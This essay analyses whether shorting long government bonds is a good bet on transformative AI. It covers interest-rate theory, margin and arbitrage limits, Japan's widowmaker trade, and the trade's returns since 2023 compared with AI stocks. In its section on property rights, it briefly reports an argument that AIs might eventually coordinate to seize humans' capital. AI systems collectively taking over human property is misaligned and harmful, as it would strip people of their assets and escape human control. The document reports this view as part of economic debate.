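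Maresca's model of a race for wealth quantifies this advantage. A household's share of AI labour is proportional to the ratio of its capital to the average, raised to the power λ. A household that is 10% richer when AI arrives gets 10% more AI labour if λ = 1, 21% more if λ = 2, and 46% more if λ = 4. A dollar of profit just before the transition could therefore be worth considerably more than a dollar today.

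Shulman's reply is a better argument for owning AI companies than for shorting bonds. According to the Ramsey rule, yields rise because people expect an extra dollar to matter less to them later. If savers expect property to matter as much as ever, or more, they have no reason to save less, and this reason for yields to rise disappears. The short seller needs other people to believe that money will soon matter less, but also needs it to keep mattering for long enough to benefit from the profit. Shulman preferred AI shares because he expected higher returns from them.

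The same conflict arises in the exceptions that Chow and colleagues list in their working paper, where people care only about relative consumption or new products keep each dollar valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth isn't a single thing, so getting richer needn't make each dollar less valuable. In both exceptions, any profit would keep its value, but the prospect of aligned AI wouldn't raise real rates, so the bet wouldn't make a profit.

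Readers discussed how likely these worlds are in the comments on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*. One argued that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the marginal value of money without stopping it, and guessed that the same would hold for AI-driven growth. Another suggested that longer lives might be an exception. If a treatment that added a century of healthy life went on sale at a high price, a dollar could become worth more than it is now. The first reader agreed that this was possible, depending on the treatment's cost and how much people cared about the distant future.

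There is one way out of the conflict. The short seller may be in a different position from the investors who set bond prices. If most bondholders expect to become rich and the short seller expects to miss out, yields can rise while the profit stays valuable. But the opposite is just as easy to imagine. In Chen's main example, total consumption rises by 50% when AI takes off, but the typical household's share of it halves. That household consumes 25% less than before. With the model's risk aversion of 4, which plays the role of σ, an extra dollar is worth:

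1 / 0.75⁴ = 3.2

or more than three times as much as before. In this model the typical household is also the one that sets prices. It would value safe bonds highly, so yields might well fall. A worker who shorted bonds would then lose money in the very state where it was needed most.

Chen adds that governments might be able to support displaced households. The economic damage from high taxes usually limits such transfers, but sufficiently explosive growth would leave enough to compensate everyone even if the transfers were extremely wasteful. In that case, an extra dollar would again be worth very little.

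### Heirs and donors

People who don't expect to enjoy the profit themselves may still want to leave it to someone, as a person with a fatal illness might invest for their children. Extinction would rule out this reason to invest too. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows in a model that even parents who care about their descendants discount the future more when extinction becomes more likely, because it would kill their descendants too. The paper concludes that a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it.

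Altruists may value money differently. A donor to AI safety research might want money most in the last few years before transformative AI. If the short position pays off in those years, a dollar of profit could do more good than a dollar today. But the profit arrives when many investors have just come to expect transformative AI. By then, governments and other donors may be taking the danger seriously, and the best projects may already have funding.

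A donor with a longer view might care about humanity's choices after the transition. The share of the world's wealth they control matters more to such a donor than their own consumption. The profit stays useful if they can invest it in something that grows as fast as the economy.

The next table returns to the four-state example. The weights for the two donors are assumptions, and extinction has a weight of zero in every row. The displaced worker's row uses Chen's figure of 3.2 for the value of money. It also assumes that yields don't rise in the second state, so the position loses 0.4 there instead of gaining 1.5.

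| Investor | Value of a dollar after early repricing | In the abundance-first state | With no transition | Value of trade, 25% chance of early repricing | Value of trade, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| AI safety donor | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Donor with a longer view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Displaced worker | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.52 |

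Both donors have a much better case for the trade than the consumer does. This partly supports Chow and colleagues, who suggested that readers consider what they could do with the money. But the result for the donor with the longer view is fragile. It assumes that yields rise sharply in a world where wealth still matters a great deal, and yields wouldn't rise if most savers cared about the future as this donor does.

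### Who would still pay

A government default would add to the short seller's profit by lowering the price of its bonds. But the short seller still needs a counterparty to pay that profit, in dollars.

With futures, the exchange's clearing house collects money from the losing side and pays the winning side every day. If yields rise over several months, most of the profit is in the trader's account before any crisis. A sudden rise in yields is riskier. If yields rose by three percentage points in a day, investors on the other side would owe about 32% of the value of their positions, but might have posted only a few percent as margin. Many couldn't pay, and the clearing house's own reserves might not cover the difference. Investors in inverse funds face a similar risk because the funds typically get their exposure through contracts with banks.

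A government struggling to borrow during an AI crisis might also ban short selling of its bonds, as US regulators temporarily did for financial companies' shares in September 2008, or tax the profits heavily. Concern about public finances may already be affecting yields. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that investors now demand extra yield on long Treasuries because US debt is growing out of control. His evidence is that a sharp fall in AI shares in early November had essentially no effect on yields. He thinks yields should have fallen if borrowing for data centres had been keeping them up. One week can't settle the question, but if he is right, short sellers have been profiting from doubts about the government whose currency they expect to spend.

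Over a longer period, the profit also depends on whether people's property rights survive. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell's essay, argues that they probably wouldn't. If AIs couldn't own property, they would find it very difficult to do business. If they could, they would end up with all the capital even while respecting what humans own, and they might eventually work together to seize that too. Trammell expects human ownership to last longer, but he sees a global tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Such a tax would take part of any fortune an investor carried through the transition.

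Even if property rights survive, cash might not be the right thing to hold. In Maresca's model, bonds carry no claim on AI labour. A short seller who wanted such a claim would have to take the profit and buy productive assets before AI arrived, so bond prices would still have to fall first.

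## Holding the position until other investors change their minds

A short seller profits from a rise in yields only if they still hold the position when it happens. The rise may take years, and yields can fall a long way first. Investors who use leverage, or who manage other people's money, often have to close the position before then.

### Margin and ruin

Suppose an investor with $100,000 shorts $300,000 of 30-year bonds that trade at face value and yield 5.5%. If yields fall by two percentage points, the price of the bonds rises by 37%, and the investor loses $111,000, which is more than they have. Yields might climb to 8.5% the following year, as the investor predicted, but they would no longer hold the short position and so wouldn't profit from the rise.

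The broker would close the position earlier if the investor couldn't add money. Assuming the broker requires margin of at least 5% of the bonds' current value, this would happen once yields had fallen by about 1.5 percentage points.

The position also gets riskier as it loses money, because the investor owes more and has less. After yields fall by one point, the investor has $51,000 and is short bonds worth $349,000, so the position has gone from three times their capital to nearly seven. If they bought back more than half of the bonds to return to three times, and yields then went back to 5.5%, they would end up with $72,000. An investor with enough capital to keep the whole position would have lost only the carry.

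Long Treasury yields have fallen by roughly this much several times in recent decades. During the financial crisis, the 30-year yield fell from about 4.3% at the start of November 2008 to about 2.5% in mid-December. As the pandemic spread, it fell from about 2.4% at the start of 2020 to about 1% on 9 March. The fall in 2020 was smaller, but bond prices are more sensitive to changes in yield when yields are low. A new 30-year bond would have gained about 38% in 2008 and 36% in 2020, so an investor who had shorted bonds worth three times their capital would have lost everything both times.

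Both of these falls reversed within about a year. The 30-year yield was above 4.5% again by June 2009 and back at about 2.4% by March 2021. An investor whose short position was no larger than their capital would have faced large losses for a few months and then recovered almost all of them. A fall in 2011 took much longer to reverse. The 30-year yield dropped from about 4.7% in February to about 2.8% in early October, and it didn't return to its earlier level until 2023.

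The table shows what different position sizes can survive, starting from a yield of 5.5% and ignoring carry.

| Short position as a multiple of capital | Fall in yields that uses up all the capital | Loss if yields fall by two points | Gain if yields rise by three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Not even a fall to zero | 18% | 16% |
| 1 | 4.1 points | 37% | 32% |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 74% | 65% |
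| 3 | 1.8 points | Everything | 97% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | Everything | 162% |

Chow and colleagues warned in their post that the market might move the wrong way first and leave the investor unable to renew the position. The table suggests this is a serious problem for anyone hoping to get rich from the trade, because positions large enough to double an investor's money wouldn't have survived 2008 or 2020.

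### Noise-trader risk

The risk of an early loss can stop investors from correcting a price even when they know exactly what an asset is worth. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) showed this in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* with a model of two assets that pay the same fixed income forever. Investors can always exchange the safe asset for $1, so its price never changes. The supply of the other asset is fixed, so its price depends on what people will pay for it.

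Some of the buyers are noise traders, whose beliefs about the future price are mistaken and change unpredictably. The others know that the asset is worth $1, but they have to sell after one period to whoever is in the market then. If the price is $0.90 today, they expect to make a profit. But the noise traders may be even gloomier next period and pay only $0.80. Each informed investor therefore buys only a limited amount:

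position = expected profit / (risk aversion × variance of next period's price)

Expected profit here means profit above what the safe asset would earn. If the typical price swing doubles, the variance quadruples and the position shrinks to a quarter of its original size.

This formula also gives a rough idea of how much an investor should short because of AI. Suppose, as in the earlier break-even calculation, that a short position gains 32% if yields jump by three percentage points and loses 1.8% in a year when they don't. Suppose also that ordinary movements in bond prices add volatility of 15%, and that the investor has a risk aversion of 3, which is fairly typical.

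| Yearly chance of repricing | Best short position, as a share of wealth | Expected gain, as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| 10% | 16% | 0.3% a year |
| 20% | 41% | 2.1% a year |

An investor who sees a 10% chance of repricing each year, about twice the break-even probability, should short bonds worth only a sixth of their wealth. The formula behind this figure isn't exact when prices can jump, but the positions it gives are far below three times capital.

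According to De Long and colleagues, this risk seriously deters informed investors only if the mistaken beliefs last about as long as those investors can wait, or longer. In their model, patient investors collect income from an underpriced asset while they wait and have several chances to sell at a good price. A short seller of Treasuries also gets several chances to close the position, but currently pays carry while waiting.

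The wait could be very long, since other investors might not change their minds until AI is visibly transforming the economy. A commenter on the 2023 post described a possible plateau, in which the few investors open to the argument accept it early and nobody else does for years. Anyone who expects such a plateau has a reason not to short bonds yet, which makes the plateau more likely.

De Long and colleagues found that investors with mistaken beliefs, or noise traders, can survive in the market, contrary to Milton Friedman's argument that they lose money to better-informed investors and eventually disappear. Noise traders who are somewhat too optimistic hold more of the risky asset, and they can earn higher average returns because the risk they create deters other investors. If new investors copy whichever strategy has recently earned the most, the mistaken beliefs can spread.

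If transformative AI is 15 years away, pension funds that never think about it may outperform every fund that shorts bonds in the meantime. But noise trader theory doesn't establish which investors are mistaken. An investor who thinks transformative AI is many decades away would consider the people shorting bonds because of it to be the noise traders.

### Limits to arbitrage

Most of the money that professional traders invest belongs to clients, who can withdraw it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models how this affects prices. In its numerical example, an asset will certainly be worth 1 at the end. Specialised fund managers know this and have 0.2 of their clients' money to invest.

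1. Pessimistic traders push the price down. It would fall to 0.7 without the managers, who invest everything they have and keep it at 0.9.
2. The traders become more pessimistic. If the managers still had 0.2 to invest, the price would fall to 0.8. But they have lost money on the asset, so they have less.
3. The clients don't understand the strategy and judge the managers by recent returns. They withdraw some of the remaining money.
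4. The managers sell part of their holding to repay the clients, which lowers the price further. It settles at 0.764, and the managers have 0.164 left.

Buying the asset at 0.9 and holding it to the end would have returned 11%. Buying it at 0.764 would return 31%, yet the managers own slightly less of it than before because their clients pulled out when the opportunity was best.

The withdrawals in this example are mild, since a 10% loss shrinks a fund by 12% in total. They account for little of the fall in price, because the price would have fallen to 0.771 even if no client had left. But if a 10% loss shrank the fund by 30%, losses and withdrawals would leave the managers with no money to invest, and the price would fall to 0.6, the same as it would be without them.

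Managers who fear such withdrawals also invest less at the start. If there is an even chance that the pessimism will deepen, they invest only 0.174 of their 0.2, so the first price is 0.874 instead of 0.9.

A fund that shorts long bonds can be forced to close its position before other investors change their minds. If yields fall, the fund loses money and its clients may withdraw. The manager then has to buy back bonds, which pushes yields down a little more and hurts any other fund with the same position.

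Clients who behave this way may be acting reasonably. They can't easily tell a good manager who has been unlucky from a bad one, and a large loss is some evidence of a bad one. This judgement is especially hard for a bet on transformative AI, because no manager has a record of making such bets successfully.

Lenders can also end the trade. Shleifer and Vishny point out that they usually demand repayment as soon as their collateral looks too small, often before clients can withdraw their money. A boss who doubts a trader's ability may close a losing position. Managers may also choose to give up because they fear withdrawals or because the losses have made them doubt the strategy.

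They cite US bank shares in 1990 and 1991 as a real case. Many fund managers bought the shares as prices fell, but prices kept falling, and many of the managers lost most of the money they were investing for clients and had to sell. The shares then did extremely well, but many of the funds didn't last long enough to benefit.

Long government bonds could stay mispriced even though many professional arbitrageurs trade bonds. Shleifer and Vishny note that professional arbitrage is concentrated in markets such as bonds, where future payments are almost certain and traders can calculate relative values. Those calculations help a trader who thinks one Treasury is slightly too expensive compared with another, but they don't help much with a bet that *all* long bonds are too expensive because of something that may happen in the 2030s.

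That bet is more like their example of buying cheap shares, which had only about a 60% chance of beating the S&P 500 over one year but a much better chance over five. They expected managers, particularly those with short track records, to avoid such strategies.

Shleifer and Vishny also expected the limits on arbitrage to weaken as more people come to understand a mispricing. Clients have been able to read the case for shorting bonds since January 2023. But Shleifer and Vishny thought investors would be slow to accept an opportunity whose returns are noisy and take years to arrive, and shorting bonds fits that description well.

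### Career risk

A manager has less incentive than the fund to hold this trade. Suppose repricing has a 10% chance each year, which makes the trade profitable on average, and clients or bosses will tolerate three years without a profit. Repricing then has a 27% chance of coming in time, so the manager will probably lose their job for making a good bet. If the yearly chance is 20%, the chance of repricing in time is still slightly below half.

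A manager who loses money on ordinary bonds when yields jump may well keep the job, because many other managers will have lost money the same way. One who loses money by shorting bonds because of AI has to explain an unusual decision alone. Even if the manager is right about AI, the bonus may come too late to be useful, as Yudkowsky pointed out.

Employees of a trading firm also have to make the kinds of trades the firm makes. Jane Street, a large trading company, is known for employing people who follow debates about AI. One commenter on the 2023 post wrote that nobody there would be using the firm's money to make a bet on interest rates that might last several years. Anyone who wanted to specialise in such bets would have to leave and find someone willing to supply hundreds of millions of dollars.

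This is one person's account of one firm, but it is plausible, since a company that makes many small profits on quick trades has little reason to tie up capital for a decade. It also suggests that someone can believe the argument and work in finance without affecting bond yields.

Pension funds can hold a position for a long time, but they have a good reason to own long bonds. They owe payments decades from now, and the present value of those payments rises when yields fall. A pension fund that had shorted bonds would also lose money on the short when that happened. Another commenter thought it would be close to illegal for a pension fund to ignore payments due after 2045 because the world would probably have ended by then. The fund's managers would gain very little personally from being right.

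A smaller bet is to hold somewhat fewer long bonds than other funds do. A bond manager who does this can still beat competitors if yields rise, and is unlikely to be fired for it if yields fall. But the gain is also small, and a few managers doing this won't move yields by three percentage points.

### Shorting Japanese government bonds

Investors have been betting against Japanese government bonds since the 1990s, with such poor results that traders call the trade the "widowmaker". According to the student newspaper Redbrick, they reasoned that a stagnant economy with rapidly growing public debt would eventually have to pay lenders more. Japan's debt is now about 207% of GDP, roughly double the G7 average, according to Xinhua's *Japan's 10-year gov't bond yield hits highest level since Sept. 1996* (2026).

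Japan's 10-year yield fell from about 3% in September 1996 to below 1% in 1998 and about 0.4% in June 2003. Someone who shorted a new 10-year bond in 1996 and held the position until the bond matured would have paid about 30% of the bond's value in interest. Overnight rates were at or near zero for most of that decade, so the cash from the sale earned almost nothing. The short seller would have lost more than a quarter of the position's value, even though the bond's price ended where it began.

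The bet sometimes worked for a while. In the summer of 2003, the 10-year yield rose from about 0.4% to 1.6% in three months, and a short position in 10-year bonds gained roughly 10%. But yields didn't keep rising, and short sellers who waited for larger gains didn't get them.

By 2016, Japan's 10-year yield was below zero. The 30-year yield fell to a record low of 0.485% that year, according to Business Insider's *The most notorious trade of the last 30 years*. Even small falls in yield were expensive for short sellers. InvestMacro's *Japan’s Infamous Widowmaker Trade* gives the example of a 10-year bond that gained over 3% when its yield fell by 0.4 percentage points. A fund that was short ten times its capital would have lost more than 30% of it.

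The short sellers also faced the Bank of Japan, which could create as much yen as it needed to buy bonds. It began holding the 10-year yield close to zero in 2016, and by June 2022 it owned almost half of all Japanese government bonds, according to the fund provider WisdomTree. In December 2022, it let the yield move as far as 0.5 percentage points from zero, up from 0.25. Sosnick (2022), in *The “Widowmaker” Pays Off as the Last Central Bank Domino Falls*, treated this as a long-awaited victory for the short sellers.

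Professional investors lost money even as yields rose. In April 2025, new US tariffs caused sharp swings in Japanese yields, forcing banks and hedge funds to close leveraged bets that the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates. A senior trader put the losses at more than $1 billion, according to Central Banking's *Yen rates losses from tariff drama top $1 billion*.

That October, the unexpected choice of Sanae Takaichi as Japan's leader raised expectations of low interest rates and cost traders roughly another $300 million. Hedge funds then reduced their positions, according to *Hedge funds cut BoJ bets after torrid year in yen rates*. These were bets on the central bank's rate and not simply on long bonds, but they show how little time leveraged investors have when a trade goes wrong.

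Long-term yields rose sharply over the next three months. In January 2026, the columnist John Authers reported in *Japan’s bond widows are finally having their day* (The Star) that shorting Japanese bonds was making money at last. A strategist at the bank Mizuho told Authers he had been betting on higher yields since June, and that nearly half of his returns had come in the previous two weeks. An investor who had closed the same position at Christmas would have missed much of the profit.

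Japan's 10-year yield reached 2.925% on 17 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s 10-year bond yield hits 3-decade high* (2026), and 3.115% in late September, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Long-Term Interest Rate Climbs to 3.115%, Highest in 30 Years*. It was therefore back to about its level of 30 years earlier. Anyone who shorted 10-year bonds throughout, replacing them as they aged, would have paid decades of carry for almost no overall change in yields.

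Another investor with the same view of Japan's debt could have done very well by shorting a new 30-year bond near the 2016 low in yields. That bond now has about 20 years left. If its yield is at least as high as the 10-year yield, its price has fallen by at least 38%, while the short seller has paid only about 5% in interest.

Japanese yields eventually rose for several reasons. Authers pointed to Takaichi's spending plans, a military build-up and rate rises by the Bank of Japan. By August and September, reporters were also blaming inflation, expensive oil and falling bond prices abroad. Japan's debt may have made investors more nervous, but it had been enormous for many years, so it can't explain why yields rose when they did.

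Japanese bonds may not have been overpriced for most of this period. With almost no inflation and overnight rates near zero, a 10-year bond yielding 1% was a reasonable investment. Many of the short sellers may have been wrong about the price, regardless of what their clients and lenders did. Someone who shorts Treasuries because of AI will also struggle to tell, during a long run of losses, whether they are early or wrong.

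### Investors who can wait

Individuals who invest their own money have no clients or boss to satisfy. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about being short 30-year government bonds. A person who keeps such a position well below their total wealth can survive a fall in yields like that of 2008 or 2020, as long as they don't need the money elsewhere, such as for living expenses after losing a job.

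A simpler option for people who already own long bonds, perhaps in a pension, is to sell them and hold short-term government debt instead. This costs about as much as the yield gap that a short seller pays, but no broker can demand more margin. If yields rise, they avoid a loss but don't make a fortune, because they can't sell more than they own.

The most patient investors may be too few to move the market. If 10,000 individuals each shorted $100,000 of long Treasuries, they would sell $1 billion, or 0.04% of the roughly $2.5 trillion that private investors held at the start of 2023. These investors could therefore be right about AI and barely affect the price, which would limit what can be inferred from bond yields.

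University endowments and large foundations have far more money, and nobody can withdraw it after a bad year. But they have to pay for scholarships, salaries or grants every year, and their investment staff answer to trustees. An endowment that shorted bonds equal to 10% of its assets would lose 3.7% of those assets if yields fell by two percentage points. It could easily afford that, but the person who proposed the trade might lose their job, particularly if the crisis that pushed yields down had also reduced the value of the endowment's shares.

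A hedge fund can require clients not to withdraw their money for a fixed period, called a lock-up. Michael Burry, who bet against US mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis, restricted withdrawals when his clients lost patience, and made them a large profit soon afterwards. Shleifer and Vishny mention lock-ups of one to three years but say they are uncommon, because clients don't want to be stuck with a bad manager. Clients of older funds with good reputations are also less likely to leave after a loss.

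A three-year lock-up may be too short for a bet on AI. If bonds have a 10% chance of repricing each year, extending the lock-up to ten years raises the chance that they reprice before it ends from 27% to 65%. Few clients would agree to wait that long for a manager with an unusual theory about bonds. A lock-up also doesn't bind lenders or brokers, so the fund would still have to keep its leverage low. If it shorted bonds equal to its capital and yields rose by three percentage points only in the tenth year, the bet would add only about 14% after carry and before the manager's fees.

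## What the trade has earned since 2023, compared with AI stocks

An investor who shorted 30-year Treasuries on 10 January 2023, the day Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their post, would have made about 25% of the amount shorted by 4 December 2026. The S&P 500 nearly doubled in that time, and Nvidia shares had risen more than tenfold by the end of 2025. Government deficits probably explain more of the short seller's profit than AI does.

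### The path of yields

The 30-year Treasury yielded about 3.7% on the day of the post. The yield rose to 5.1% in October 2023, fell below 4% by the end of December, and was about 3.9% in mid-September 2024. It had risen by only 0.2 percentage points in 20 months, even though OpenAI had released GPT-4 and its first reasoning model in that time. During 2025 the yield ranged from about 4.4% to 5.1%.

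Nearly half of the total rise came after February 2026, when the war with Iran began and oil prices went up. The 30-year Treasury yield was 4.632% on 27 February. In July it stayed above 5% for 13 trading days in a row, the longest run since 2007 (Ma, *US 30-year Treasury streak*, 2026). It passed 5.61% on 29 September (The Straits Times, *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002*, 2026) and touched 5.69%, a 24-year high, around 1 October (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). By 4 December it had fallen to 5.39%.

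The real 30-year yield was about 1.5% on the day of the post. It reached roughly 2.6% in October 2023, fell below 2% in September 2024, averaged 2.66% in April 2026 and was 3.31% on 3 December 2026. The gap between nominal and real yields narrowed slightly over the period, so higher expected inflation doesn't explain the rise in nominal yields. This fits the theory, which is about real rates, but deficits and heavy borrowing can also raise real rates.

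### The return on a plain short position

The 30-year bond of January 2023 now has about 26 years left. If it pays a 3.74% coupon and yields 5.39% today, its price has fallen from $100 to about $77. The table shows what a short seller would have earned, assuming an average overnight rate of 4.5% and a borrowing fee of 0.2% a year.

| Item | Per $100 of bonds shorted |
|---|---|
| Fall in the bond's price | +$23.00 |
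| Interest on the sale proceeds | +$17.70 |
| Coupons owed to the lender | −$14.60 |
| Borrowing fee | −$0.80 |
| Profit | +$25.30 |

Carry was positive over the period because the Federal Reserve kept overnight rates above 5% from mid-2023 to September 2024, while the short seller owed a coupon of 3.74%. Someone who opens the same position today pays about 1.8% a year to hold it. Shorting a fund that holds long Treasuries, such as TLT, would have earned about as much as shorting the bond. A small investor whose broker kept the interest on the proceeds would have made less than $8.

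The position's profit was about $22 in October 2023, but it had fallen to $5 ten weeks later and was still $5 in September 2024. By the end of February 2026 it was about $16. An investor with a three-year limit would have earned a modest return and missed the rise that followed.

Shorting inflation-linked bonds, which Chow and colleagues also suggested, would have done better. If consumer prices rose by 13% over the period, shorting a 30-year TIPS earned about $34 before borrowing fees. Inflation increased what the short seller owed, but real yields rose more than nominal yields, and the price of a TIPS is more sensitive to real yields than the price of a nominal bond is to nominal yields.

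### Inverse funds and stocks

The next table compares these returns with those of stocks. It assumes that the plain short seller shorted bonds equal to their capital and kept the capital in cash, so the return includes interest on both. The figures for TBF, TBT and TTT are estimates, not the funds' published returns, and assume bond volatility of 14% and fees of 1% a year.

| Position opened on 10 January 2023 | Return to 4 December 2026 | Worst fall from a peak |
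|---|---|---|
| Cash at the overnight rate | +19% | None |
| Plain short of long Treasuries | +45% | 13% |
| TBF (single inverse) | +40% | 17% |
| TBT (double inverse) | +57% | 32% |
| TTT (triple inverse) | +64% | 46% |
| S&P 500, with dividends | +96% | At least 19% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | About +160% by the end of 2025 | About 40% |
| Nvidia | More than +1,000% by the end of 2025 | 37% |

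All the short positions had their worst fall when yields dropped by more than a percentage point after October 2023. TTT lost almost half its value in that fall. It ended only seven percentage points ahead of TBT, because the daily reset cancelled most of the benefit of its extra leverage. TTT's return also depends on volatility, and would be about 75% if volatility were 13% but about 53% if it were 15%.

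High overnight rates helped the inverse funds even more than they helped the plain short seller. A triple inverse fund earns interest on its own money and, in effect, on the proceeds of shorting bonds worth three times as much. Without this interest, TTT would have lost about a fifth of its value, even though yields rose 1.65 percentage points.

The S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), up from about 3,919 on the day of the post. That gain remained after a bad autumn in which the index had been on course, a week earlier, for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

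Nvidia fell another 7.8% on 4 December, but it would have had to lose nearly nine-tenths of its value since the end of 2025 to do no better than the plain short.

Even adjusted for risk, the plain short returned less than the S&P 500. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the return above cash divided by volatility, was about 0.4, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for the S&P 500. An investor who used leverage to make the two positions equally volatile would have earned about twice as much above cash from the stocks.

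### What people who made the bet reported

Few people have said publicly that they shorted bonds because of AI. Paul Christiano was already short 30-year government bonds when the post appeared. If he opened the position in 2021, when yields were near 2%, and kept it, he has made much more per dollar than someone who waited for the post. If he closed it when yields fell in late 2023, he missed most of their later rise.

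In November 2023, several investors and AI researchers discussed how to profit from advanced AI on the web forum LessWrong. They recommended shorting long bonds and buying shares in chipmakers and large technology companies. A participant later reviewed the advice and judged that chip stocks had looked good, big technology companies okay and the bond short "less good".

Yields have risen since that review, but its conclusion still holds for anyone who followed the advice in November 2023. The 30-year yield was then about 4.8%, so a short position opened that month has made only about 6% of the amount shorted. It was losing money for most of 2024 and much of 2025, when yields were below that level. Nvidia's share price roughly quadrupled between November 2023 and the end of 2025. Opening the short in January 2023 instead made the bond trade about four times as profitable, but investors could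 not have used the argument about AI to choose the month.

A reader of the same discussion tested its stock picks about a year later. Six of the companies mentioned, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, would have returned 60% a year if weighted by market value. But a robotics and AI index fund also mentioned there had made only 12% in 2024. Its largest holdings included a photo-app company and a software firm best known for owning bitcoin. So "buy AI stocks" was also imprecise advice, and comparing the trade with Nvidia relies on hindsight about which company won.

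In 2026, an investor on the Effective Altruism Forum reported shorting Treasury bond futures equal to 6% of their net worth and planned to short more. In 2025, they had used futures on short-term rates to bet that rates would rise around 2030, because they expected rates to fall first.

The investor expected AI to raise real rates by making capital more productive, but also listed political pressure on the Fed, lower tax revenue if AI replaced workers, and doubts about US debt if AI failed to raise growth. Another reader objected that job losses would lead the Fed to cut rates, which would help bondholders.

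If the investor had opened the position at the start of 2026, it would have earned about 7% by December, or 0.4% of their net worth. A cautious investor would choose a position of roughly this size, and it would barely change their finances. The result is also hard to learn from. Yields rose, but only some of the investor's reasons for expecting that require AI to be transformative.

### Whether AI caused the rise

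Analysts at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International. They think inflation and deficits matter more. They attribute about 70% of the AI effect to expectations of faster productivity growth and 25% to AI companies' borrowing.

If these shares held for the whole rise since January 2023, AI would account for 0.33 of the 1.65 percentage points, and productivity hopes for 0.23. About $3 of the short seller's $25 profit would then have come from productivity hopes, the same amount as they earned because overnight rates were higher than the bond's coupon.

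A rise of 0.23 points is also well below the half point that Chow and colleagues' model gives for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Even that smaller rise may overstate investors' expectations of transformative AI, since they could expect useful software and a somewhat faster economy without expecting 30% growth. The internet proved important but didn't make savings pointless, yet ING notes that the real 10-year yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom, compared with about 2.9% in October.

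Others see a larger role for AI. In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, Yasmin (2026) reports that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks rising yields may reflect an expected productivity boom as well as inflation and debt. Research by AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, instead points to borrowing.

AMRO studied 14 large bond deals by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026. On announcement days, the 10-year Treasury yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more than on other days, and real yields by 0.031 points more, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). The five companies borrowed about $160 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, equal to a fifth of what the Treasury raised in 10-, 20- and 30-year securities.

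If none of these effects faded, the 14 announcements together would have raised the 10-year yield by about half a percentage point, more than a third of its rise since the post. That is an upper estimate for these deals, because bond prices often recover once investors have absorbed a large sale. Companies also choose when to borrow, so something else may have moved yields on the same days.

The AMRO result gives little support to shorting bonds on the basis of the Ramsey rule. If investors expected explosive growth, they would expect higher short-term real rates in future. On the announcement days, expected short-term rates didn't change significantly, but the term premium rose by 0.025 points. Investors seem to have reacted mainly to the amount of long-term debt they were being asked to buy.

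The economist Robin Brooks doubts that even AI companies' borrowing has raised yields much. In the dot-com boom, American companies outside finance invested so much that they became net borrowers. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, points out that they were still saving more than they invested through the end of March 2026. The government was the large borrower, which is good evidence that deficits are raising yields more than AI is. It doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because companies that save less than before leave less money for others to borrow, even if they remain net savers.

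Brooks's second argument comes from the fall in AI stocks in early November. Two-year and 10-year Treasury yields fell that week, but the yield investors expected on a 10-year bond bought ten years later didn't. He reasons that this distant yield should have dropped if AI had been holding it up. The 30-year yield fits his account. It fell by only 0.05 percentage points that week and then rose by 0.22, its largest weekly gain since April 2025, according to Dow Jones. By 25 November it was just 0.075 points lower than at the end of October, despite a bad month for stocks.

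But Brooks's "natural experiment" wasn't clean, because the US midterm elections took place in the same week, and an election can change what investors expect of future deficits as well as of data-centre regulation. Long yields had also reacted strongly to AI news a few weeks earlier. Smith (2026), in *THINK Ahead*, described how a rise of 0.20 points in two-year swap rates disappeared within hours when trouble at the data-centre company CoreWeave became public in October. The 30-year yield fell on 15 October by the most in a year, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.427%* (2026).

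In *Why are yields rising?* (2026), the finance blogger Jesper Rangvid looks at the rise in yields since 2023 across several countries. He says higher expected growth doesn't explain it, and oil and inflation explain only part of the increase in 2026. He thinks investors want a larger premium for holding long-term bonds, most likely because of deficits and public debt. Yields also rose in Japan, Germany, France and Britain, which have few of the companies building AI. But American borrowing could still have affected yields there, because investors can move money between countries.

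These accounts disagree about how much AI borrowing matters, but none attributes most of the rise to an expectation of transformative AI. By ING's estimate, the most favourable numerical one, the short seller earned a few dollars for the intended reason. The rest came from a bet on American public finances and Fed policy that the short seller may not have meant to make.

### Why stocks earned more

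A short position in bonds makes money only if investors change their minds about the whole economy, whereas Nvidia's shareholders needed only a few large companies to buy a lot of chips. Shareholders can profit if AI becomes about as important as the internet, or even if the chip buyers never earn their money back, as long as the shareholders sell in time.

Share prices can also rise without limit, while the gain on a short position is capped. Stocks usually provide income while investors hold them, whereas holding a short position in long bonds costs money except in unusual periods such as 2023 and 2024.

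Stocks have beaten the bond short since 2023, but they may not keep doing so. AI companies' shares now cost far more than they did then, and some have already done badly. According to Xinhua, Oracle's share price fell on 4 December to its lowest in more than three years, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its target. An investor who bought Oracle as an AI stock in early 2024 would have earned more by holding cash.

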